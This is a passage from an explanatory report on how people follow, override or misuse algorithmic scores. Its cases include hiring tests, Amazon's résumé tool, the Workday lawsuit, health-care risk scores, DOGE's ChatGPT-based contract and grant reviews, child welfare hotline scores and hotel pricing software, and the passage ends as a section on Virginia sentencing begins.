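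Each company introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the economists could compare locations that had just adopted it with locations that had not, using data on nearly 266,000 hires. They measured how long people stayed, because turnover at these companies was high. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, often after several weeks of paid training.

Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25 percent longer, and the chance that a new worker would last a year rose by 7.5 percentage points. Managers still made the hiring decisions, so the rating could have this effect only by changing whom they chose. The companies did not randomly choose when each location introduced the test, and a location might have made other changes at the same time. But the result held after the economists controlled for local unemployment, company-wide changes in each year and each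 location's existing trend.

Managers overrode the rating often. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant from the same pool went without a job. Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. Four greens are left over, so her one yellow hire counts as four exceptions. The most she could have made is 18, by hiring three yellows and leaving out all six greens. Her exception rate is

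4 ÷ 18 ≈ 22 percent

which happens to be the average the economists found. Dividing by the maximum matters because a manager with few green applicants, or many jobs to fill, has to hire some yellows whatever she thinks of the test.

Managers who made more exceptions to the software's ranking hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher, or roughly 10 percentage points, went with stays about 6 percent shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. A manager may make exceptions because she learned something useful in the interview, because she likes people who share her interests, or because she overrates her ability to judge character. The shorter stays suggest that useful knowledge was not the main reason, since it should have led to longer ones.

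The test also helped less where managers ignored it more often. It lengthened workers' stays in the job by about 26 percent at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 percent at locations with a rate one standard deviation above the average.

Sometimes a manager passed over a well-rated applicant one month and the company hired that person later, which allowed a more direct comparison. Greens who had been passed over for a red applicant stayed 14 percent longer than that red, and yellows stayed 12 percent longer. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellow, but that estimate is too imprecise to mean much.

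### What managers might have known

A manager could reasonably object that she wasn't trying to hire people who would stay. Perhaps she saw that an applicant rated yellow would work unusually fast and accepted that he might leave after two months. How long he stayed would then be the wrong measure of her judgement.

Hoffman and colleagues compared output per hour, which six of the companies recorded for 62,427 workers. These workers averaged 8.4 tasks an hour. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who completed 0.11 fewer tasks an hour, a difference that is not statistically significant. Given the margin of error, their hires could have been faster by at most about 0.08 tasks an hour. So managers who made many exceptions do not seem to have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work.

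This answers the objection only for speed. A manager may have wanted someone honest or pleasant to work with, though these jobs involved no teamwork. The output records also cover only about a quarter of hires.

The data also show only whom managers hired, not whom they made offers to. A manager who hires a yellow applicant after every green has turned her down appears to have overridden the test, and she may also work at a place where good people don't want to stay. The economists got similar results when they repeated the analysis for pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this was less likely to happen. That makes declined offers a less plausible explanation but doesn't rule them out.

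The study is mainly evidence about human resources staff who generally did not supervise the people they hired, and so had little chance to find out when they had been wrong. An engineer choosing a colleague may know much more that a questionnaire misses. The managers who made the most exceptions did worse on average, but this does not mean that every exception was a mistake.

### Following a biased recommendation

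If managers make fewer exceptions, the quality of the hires depends more on the software. Wilson and colleagues tested what happens when the software prefers applicants of a particular race.

Researchers recruited people online and asked them to choose three out of five applicants to interview for a job. Two of the applicants were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers had checked that the first four had similarly good work histories. They signalled each applicant's race through names and memberships of student and cultural groups. Participants had four minutes for each job. They did the first without help and the next three with recommendations that seemed to come from an AI, though the researchers had set them in advance. The analysis covers 528 people and 1,526 choices.

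Participants who avoided the unqualified applicant had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often participants chose two White applicants for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or sales engineer.

| Recommendations shown | Share of recommendations favouring White applicants | Participants choosing two White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | None shown | 49% |
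| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

The moderate bias towards White applicants matched what the researchers had found when three real language models ranked similar résumés. Participants copied it almost exactly. Compared with neutral recommendations, a shift of 24 percentage points in the recommendations moved their choices by 26 points, a pass-through of about 1.1. Under severe bias the pass-through fell to

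(90.4 − 48.8) ÷ (100 − 50) ≈ 0.8

so people held back slightly when every recommended applicant belonged to the same group. They held back a little more for low-status jobs, choosing two White applicants 85 percent of the time when the software recommended only White applicants and 14 percent of the time when it recommended none.

The software influenced even participants who called its recommendations poor. For high-status jobs, they were still about 45 percent less likely to prefer White applicants when the software recommended only non-White applicants. Hiring experience made no clear difference to the software's influence.

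Wilson and colleagues also tested whether taking an implicit association test before choosing would reduce the bias. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and companies use similar ones in training. About half the participants took it, and they chose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job up to 13 percent more often than the others. This is only a trend, since none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The result also reflects which applicants people preferred overall, so it doesn't show that they followed the recommendations any less.

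The experiment probably exaggerates how closely a working recruiter would follow such software. The four qualified applicants were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the recommendation and had little else to guide their choice. Nobody had to work with the person chosen. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study had interviews to go on and regularly departed from the ratings. But real recruiters may come to trust software that is usually right. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a formal model in which better software gives people less reason to stay attentive, so a person can do worse with a very good algorithm than with a mediocre one.

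The same willingness to follow a score can also make hiring fairer. In a field experiment by the economist Mallory Avery and her co-authors, evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when the evaluators could see the applicants' AI scores. The software would have had to be substantially biased against women for a company to hire fewer of them with it than without it.

### Where the software gets its preferences

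Screening software is usually trained on a company's own records, which describe only the people the company hired. If its recruiters reject everyone who has taken a long career break, the records contain no such workers, and the software has no data on whether those applicants would have done well.

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that an algorithm can remove a human bias only if recruiters' past decisions were inconsistent enough. Otherwise, in his model, it copies the bias or makes it worse. If 50 of 1,000 applicants with career breaks get through because a recruiter happened to be lenient, the employer can see how those 50 turned out. If most did well, the program can learn to rank such applicants higher than the recruiters did. Cowgill also tested résumé screening in practice and, according to Jabarian and Henkel, found that letting an algorithm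 override people's hiring decisions affected both how often applicants accepted jobs and how productive they were.

A company can also collect the missing evidence on purpose. Suppose a program predicts that one applicant has a 60 percent chance of succeeding, give or take 5 points, and another has a 55 percent chance, give or take 20. A program that ranks applicants by the prediction alone picks the first. One that adds the margin of error to the prediction picks the second, who scores 75 against 65. The company will sometimes waste an interview this way, but it learns about people it has rarely hired, and the results improve the program's later predictions. Jabarian and Henkel cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues as evidence that changing how a screening algorithm chooses significantly affects the quality of the applicants who reach an interview.

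The best-known case of a program copying an old pattern comes from Amazon. In the mid-2010s the company built an experimental tool to rate job applicants and trained it on résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men. The tool learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's sports team. Amazon abandoned the tool, and Reuters revealed the story in 2018.

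Much less is known about whether any woman missed out on a job because of the tool. Amazon said that its recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates. People who had worked on it told Reuters that recruiters did look at its recommendations, but never relied on them alone. Neither Amazon nor these people said whom the recruiters would have hired without the tool. The evidence shows that the software ranked women unfairly, but not that it kept them out of Amazon, though the episode is often told that way.

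### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, and got none of them. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* recounts that one rejection arrived in the middle of the night on a weekend, and that he concluded no person could have read his application. His suspicion is reasonable, but the timing is weak evidence for it, because a program can send an e-mail hours after a recruiter has made a decision. A program can also reject applicants without ranking them, by applying a simple rule the employer has set, such as requiring a licence.

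In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers. His lawyers argue that Workday acts as the employers' agent when its software recommends or rejects applicants, so it must answer for discrimination as an employer would. Workday replies that it only supplies software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the agent argument proceed. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The case therefore rests mainly on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to.

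In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join the case's age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 did. On 22 June 2026 she allowed most of an expanded complaint to proceed, including claims under California law by people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere (Black Enterprise, *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*, 2026). None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates.

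In September the applicants asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of everyone the software had screened, possibly millions of people. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, the applicants argue that Workday's tools apply the same screening logic at every employer, so a court can decide once for everybody whether that logic produces unfair results.

Workday opposed the request on 10 November 2026 and also asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's two filings. The dispute concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new opening. Workday says each customer chooses whether to switch these on and how to set them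 up, and that it "made none of the decisions" the applicants challenge. It argues that a court would have to examine each job separately to find out whether the employer had handed over the decision.

The hiring research gives each side some support. Wilson and colleagues' results make it hard to argue that a biased score is harmless because a person makes the final decision. But Hoffman and colleagues found that managers with the same test used it very differently, and that its effect shrank where they overrode it more. If Workday's customers vary as much, the same score could have determined who got an interview at one company and made no difference at another. That possibility helps Workday's argument against a single trial for everyone, but not its broader claim that its customers alone made the decisions.

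Workday also points to the applicants' own statements, which describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. It is right to compare these two groups, but the similarity shows little because most applications for most jobs end in rejection or silence. A better comparison would test whether older or Black applicants were rejected more often, relative to others, where the features were on. The applicants' evidence also has a gap. Workday says their expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday and its customers provided did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causes.

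Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members could still sue Workday individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). The applicants have told the court that few of them could afford to do so, Hoff (2026) reported in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*.

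## Who gets care or public money when software scores the cases?

Many American hospitals run programmes for people with complicated illnesses, in which dedicated nurses coordinate their care and doctors keep appointments free for them. The programmes are expensive, so a hospital can offer them to only a few patients and has to choose among many, much like a recruiter with 400 applications. Hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need the programmes most. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

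### A score that predicted spending

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used score at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict what their care would cost the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme. If a patient scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital sent their primary care doctor information from their records and asked whether the patient would benefit from the programme.

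The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 percent of scores, care for Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541, and care for white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients.

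Suppose two patients both have diabetes and heart disease. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $9,000 a year. The other can't get time off work and misses appointments, so her care costs $7,200. Software that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher, although the two are equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers like this, along with distrust of the health system and the way some doctors treat Black patients, explain the difference in spending between Black and white patients. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

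To estimate the effect on automatic enrolment, the researchers simulated a score without this bias. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

A hospital probably could not achieve that much in practice, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the software was meant to predict. The researchers also trained new models without that information, and these are a better guide to what a hospital would gain by predicting illness instead of cost. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic illness, a smaller change than in the simulation.

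### How much did the doctors correct?

Doctors could have offset some of the bias by enrolling the sickest patients the software referred to them. The table compares the patients who enrolled, 1.3 percent of the sample, with groups of the same size chosen in other ways.

| How patients are chosen | Black share of those enrolled |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
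| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% |

The Black share of enrolled patients was 0.9 percentage points higher than it would have been if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. Choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 8.6 points higher than random choice. Doctors therefore made about a tenth of the possible correction, and the 0.9-point difference could easily be due to chance.

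Doctors did not fully control enrolment, which also depended on where patients were treated, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had been continuous. Doctors were also badly placed to notice the problem, because they could see that their own patients were ill but not that another doctor's sicker patient had a lower score. The hospital did not ask them about patients below the 55th percentile.

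After finishing the study, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Among them, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs but had the software predict an index of cost and health instead of future cost. This cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

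They planned to put these improvements into a later version of the score. The 84 percent comes from a test on the company's data, so it doesn't measure how hospitals' choice of patients has changed since 2019. For the improvements to affect that choice, the company had to release the new version and hospitals had to use it. Other manufacturers also needed to change their scores, because predicting cost was standard across the industry. An actuaries' review of the ten most widely used scores had judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

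### nH Predict and the day a patient goes home

Software can also influence how long care lasts. UnitedHealthcare is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, which give older Americans government-funded health benefits through a private insurer. Its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in 2020 for more than $1 billion. NaviHealth's program nH Predict estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need, for example in a nursing home after leaving hospital.

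According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers had set employees a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is about five hours, so a single extra night would miss the target if it applied to each patient. If it applied to an employee's average instead, she could give one patient more time only by giving others less.

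RealPage used its 1 percent band only to count acceptances, whereas in STAT's account 1 percent was a target for the staff. A high acceptance rate might therefore show only that staff feared missing the target. Sending patients home on the predicted day, whether or not they were ready, would also make the software look more accurate, as happens in the model of home valuations.

UnitedHealth says it uses nH Predict only as a guide. That could be true even if STAT's report is right, since an employee may be free to depart from a prediction in any one case and still have to account for her monthly numbers. To find out how much difference the program made, someone would have to compare each predicted stay with what the patient's doctor recommended, what the insurer approved and what happened to the patient afterwards.

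The families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023, alleging that the program overrode doctors' decisions and led the insurer to stop paying for care that patients still needed. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The plaintiffs argue that the insurer's own documents described claim decisions as the work of its clinical staff and doctors, so the contract claim depends partly on whether those people made the decisions.

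The evidence on that point was still coming out in 2026. On 9 March a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents in six of the seven categories the patients had requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The documents include internal records on whether the company designed the program to override doctors' judgement, Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reported.

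In August UnitedHealth asked to add a filed-rate defence, which generally prevents customers from suing over a price that a regulator has accepted. The defence matters because the patients claim that they overpaid for their insurance, as well as that they lost care. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), their lawyers objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 4 September, and the case had not yet gone to trial.

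### The "munchable" contracts

In February 2025 President Trump ordered US government agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The order gave a role to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new White House unit then run by Elon Musk. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, DOGE software engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote a program to find contracts the department could do without. He had no experience in health care or government when he started on 17 March, and he finished the first version on his second day.

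ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the code and the list of contracts it had flagged. The program sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract to an older OpenAI model, though the opening pages of a contract often contain only a thin summary of the work. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it. The model first extracted details such as the contract's value, then decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel.

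The prompt included instructions to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag services that VA employees could easily take over, but no explanation of how a VA hospital works or which services the law requires. According to ProPublica's analysis of the prompt, the model flagged internet service for VA offices because it was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, which it classified as administrative support after finding none of the details it was searching for.

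The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected such errors. He thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found corrections in the prompt only for contracts the model had failed to flag.

The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia gave VA employees a list with those contracts at the top, and said that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and that the VA would not cancel services for veterans without a plan to replace them.

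Employees described a less careful process. Some told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decision. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one e-mail limited them to 255 characters. Reviews could therefore be rushed, but these examples don't show how the VA reviewed Lavingia's list.

The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen of them on the program's list. They included maintenance of a gene sequencing machine used in cancer research and analysis of blood samples for another project. Kasperowicz put the total number of VA contracts at 76,000. If officials had ignored the program and cancelled 600 contracts at random, the expected number on its list would have been about

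600 × 2,000 ÷ 76,000 ≈ 16

So two dozen matches are weak evidence that the list guided the cuts. But the true number of matches could be much higher, because the VA had refused to tell Congress exactly what it had cancelled, and reporters could count only the contracts they could trace. The cancellation dates would also help show whether the list played a part, since the VA may have dropped some of these contracts before the program existed. Two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Angus King, asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

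### 1,162 questions about grants

DOGE's review of humanities grants is much better documented, because the people who lost funding sued. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) pays for research, books, museums and similar projects. Expert panels, its staff and an outside council normally review an application before the chair decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about 20 years, could remember only a couple of cancelled grants.

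*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) uses e-mails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct the 2025 review of grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). NEH staff first rated grants from the Biden years as having a low, medium or high connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or other subjects the new administration opposed, or marked them "not applicable". On 13 March they sent the spreadsheet to Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in their twenties. Neither had previously worked in government or reviewed humanities projects.

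Fox treated a grant as DEI whenever the staff had rated it as a risk, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the groups that sued. For the grants marked "not applicable", he gave ChatGPT 1,162 short descriptions from the spreadsheet, each with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and later testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

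Asking whether something relates "at all" to DEI makes a yes more likely. ChatGPT answered yes for a study of ancient writings attributed to Moses, on the grounds that the project would shed light on Jewish thought. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes. Its explanation summarised that project and added "#DEI", without naming any connection between the two.

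Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, was supposed to have the final say, but the record suggests that he had little say. He testified that he did not consider an anthology of Holocaust fiction by Soviet Jewish writers wasteful or related to DEI, but DOGE cancelled its grant anyway, according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that DOGE put his signature on the cancellation letters. The NEH's chief information officer apologised to one group of grant holders and told them that staff like him had not known it was happening.

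In early April the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University, lost the rest of a $60,000 fellowship that she said had required her to take leave from teaching. Fortune (2026) reported that a museum lost $350,000 for a new heating and cooling system.

ChatGPT may have made less difference than these examples suggest. On 12 March, the day before NEH staff sent their ratings, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants with about $322 million unspent, which he presumed the government could take back. McDonald testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate". Wolfson said the two men later made clear that they also wanted to cut grants that had nothing to do with DEI but did not fit the administration's priorities. If they meant to cancel nearly everything, ChatGPT mainly supplied reasons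 for decisions they would have made anyway.

The court exhibits could help settle this, because they include ChatGPT's answers and the lists of grants to cancel and to keep. If grants with a "no" were cancelled almost as often as those with a "yes", the answers probably mattered little. If most grants with a "no" were kept, that would be good evidence that the answers affected Fox and Cavanaugh's decisions, though the two men could have reached similar judgements by reading the descriptions themselves.

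In May 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations had violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", PBS reported. She ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately.

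### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

People with better information than Fox and Cavanaugh sometimes correct the software. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scores each case from 1 to 20. It uses public records to predict whether the authorities will later place a child outside the home or receive another report about the child. If the score for placement risk is 18 or higher, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

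In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied 11,802 reports from before and after the program's introduction. They left out cases the county was legally required to investigate. Workers investigated about 45 percent of the rest in both periods, but they changed which ones they chose. Among cases that the program would place in the highest-risk group, the investigation rate rose from 58 to 71 percent, which shows that workers were paying attention to the scores.

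The county then discovered that some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so the program could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. The researchers recalculated the scores from the corrected data and compared them with the ones the workers had seen.

| Score the workers saw | Correct score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's approval needed to close the case | All such cases | 66% |
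| Supervisor's approval needed to close the case | Approval should not have been needed | 57% |
| 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |

The workers were about twice as likely to investigate when a score in the middle range was too low. If they had simply followed the scores, they would have investigated cases with similar scores at similar rates, whether or not the scores were correct. Among cases that should have been in the highest-risk group, they investigated roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

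The outcomes of the investigations support their judgement. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers arranged services for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the other families.

The workers corrected scores that were too high less often. These corrections were clear only in the top range of scores, and workers still investigated 57 percent of the cases the program had wrongly put in the highest-risk group. Some of those investigations may have been sensible, because many errors were small and a worrying call can justify a visit whatever the score.

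The workers could listen to the caller and look up the family's records themselves. The fault had put zeros into the program's calculation, but the correct history was still in the county's data system. A worker who found three earlier reports about a family could therefore treat the case as serious without knowing that the program had a fault. The doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study also had their patients' records, but their software was using the right data to predict the wrong thing, which is much harder to notice from one patient's file.

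The program did not show the reasons for a score or the data behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the data might have helped workers spot the zeros, or might have led them not to check the original records.

The researchers could not ethically assign wrong scores at random. They also had to calculate the correct scores afterwards, when some records had changed. For example, if an investigation had identified a different adult as responsible for the abuse, the recalculated score could reflect something the hotline worker could not have known. The researchers believe that such updates mattered much less than the zeros.

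The workers had also learned to assess families before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who had always worked with a score, would do as well. The data end in December 2017, 16 months after the program began, which is too early to tell.

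## When do people overrule software, and are they right to?

The hotline workers in Allegheny County often noticed when a family's risk score was too low, but the hiring managers who most often overrode a job test hired people who left sooner. Laboratory research on whether people trust software has also produced two findings that seem to contradict each other.

### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

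Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were especially likely to avoid it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Algorithm aversion, the preference for a human over a more accurate algorithm, may come from a wish to stay in control, a dislike of letting machines judge people, or a belief that experts know things no algorithm does.

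*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. For example, someone who first guesses 100 and then hears an estimate of 200 might settle on 130 if the estimate came from a person and 150 if it came from an algorithm. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals who made forecasts regularly. These professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

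The two findings describe people in different positions. Aversion is strongest after someone has watched the algorithm make mistakes, and a person who receives a single piece of advice has not seen any. Expertise and confidence in one's own estimate also make people less likely to rely on the software. Without these influences, opinion may be fairly even. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people were about equally divided when asked to choose between a human and an algorithm in various settings. The paper also reports that many switched to the algorithm once they learned something about it, and many others did not.

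Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking other information. It can lead someone to act on a wrong output, or to miss a problem because the system gave no warning. A busy person can show automation bias without liking algorithms. Someone who agrees with a system isn't necessarily showing automation bias, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control the output, such as the hiring study with biased recommendations.

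### What it costs to refuse

Whether people overrule an algorithm may depend less on their opinion of it than on what happens to them if they do. Albright studied American bail judges, who decide whether a defendant can go home before trial, when they received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release.

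A mistake matters more to a judge who is facing re-election. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Their opinion of the algorithm is unlikely to have changed so briefly around an election. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so following the software more closely did not make the decisions noticeably better.

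How often people overrule software also depends on whether they can adjust its recommendations or only accept or reject them. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Someone who thinks a forecast is 5 percent too high can lower it instead of rejecting it. But an employer may count that adjustment as a refusal, as with recommended rents.

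### How a less accurate person can improve the result

Suppose software and a caseworker judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. The software gets 80 right and the caseworker gets 70. They disagree on 34 cases, and the software is right in 22 of those and the caseworker in the other 12.

| When she overrides the software | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Cases right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
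| Never | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Whenever they disagree | 12 | 22 | 70 |
| In 10 of the disagreements, chosen at random | About 3.5 | About 6.5 | About 77 |
| In 10 disagreements where she has extra information | 8 | 2 | 86 |

The caseworker is equally knowledgeable in every row, but she beats the software only in the last one, where she has some way to tell which of its answers are wrong, such as a phone call that contradicts the database. With yes-or-no answers, overriding improves the total if she is right in more than half of the cases she overrides, whatever her accuracy across all 100 cases.

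*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment showing that people can be right or wrong to overrule software. Participants worked with an AI system that was 73 percent accurate at each of two tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

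For every 100 hotel reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With the birds, they corrected 17 more answers per 100 than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the caseworker example shows that being better overall is neither necessary nor sufficient for making that decision well.

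### Hotel managers and recommended prices

In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied this choice at nine small European hotels, all clients of a company that recommends room prices. Eight were in resorts and one was in a city. Most were family-run, with about 50 rooms each. The data covered roughly 14 months and almost 6 million daily observations of prices and recommendations.

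The managers mostly refused recommendations by doing nothing. The recommended price for a given room and arrival date changed about every seven days, but managers changed the actual price only about every 35 days. Copying a recommendation took one click, while entering a different price required opening another screen.

When managers did change a price that had previously matched the recommendation, they copied the new recommendation exactly 84 percent of the time, and 95 percent of the time if the recommendation had moved by more than 10 percent. Garcia and colleagues explain that a large change catches the attention of managers who are too busy to work out a price themselves, so they accept the recommended one.

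When managers entered their own price, a 1 percent change in the recommendation was associated with a price change of about 0.72 percent. One reason the price moved less may be that the software overstated changes to prompt managers to act. Garcia and colleagues estimated from the pattern of prices that it did so by a factor of about 1.2. If the best price for a €100 room had risen to €110, it would have recommended €112. Managers who expected this would change the price by less than the software recommended. Managers were also most likely to take the trouble to set their own price when they knew something that contradicted the software, such as that the hotel's chef was on leave.

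The economists estimated that the hotels would have made more profit if they had let the software set prices. They calculated how much profit each hotel lost by not charging the best prices. Compared with never changing prices, the existing arrangement reduced this loss by 1 to 3 percent, while letting the software set prices would have reduced it by 4 to 36 percent, depending on the hotel. About 80 percent of the improvement would have come from changing prices more often.

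In the model, managers could discover most of what determined the best price, while the software had access to only a small part of it. The software still did better because using its information took no effort, whereas the managers rarely found time to gather and use theirs.

These are estimates from a model, and nobody measured the profits of a hotel that handed over control to the software. The model also assumes that a manager who takes the time to set her own price gets it right, so it cannot test whether those overrides made money. It supports the narrower conclusion that leaving old prices in place was expensive. Even that may not have been a mistake from the managers' point of view, because updating prices would have taken time from guests, staff and repairs.

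Workload matters in larger businesses too. Garcia and colleagues cite research by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca on managers at a large fashion retailer, who received recommended prices during sales. The number of prices a manager had to set strongly affected whether she followed the recommendations. This helps explain why managers override the software, but doesn't show whether doing so raised the retailer's profits.

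### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies on their risk of committing another crime. A low score came with a recommendation against jail or prison, but judges could ignore it.

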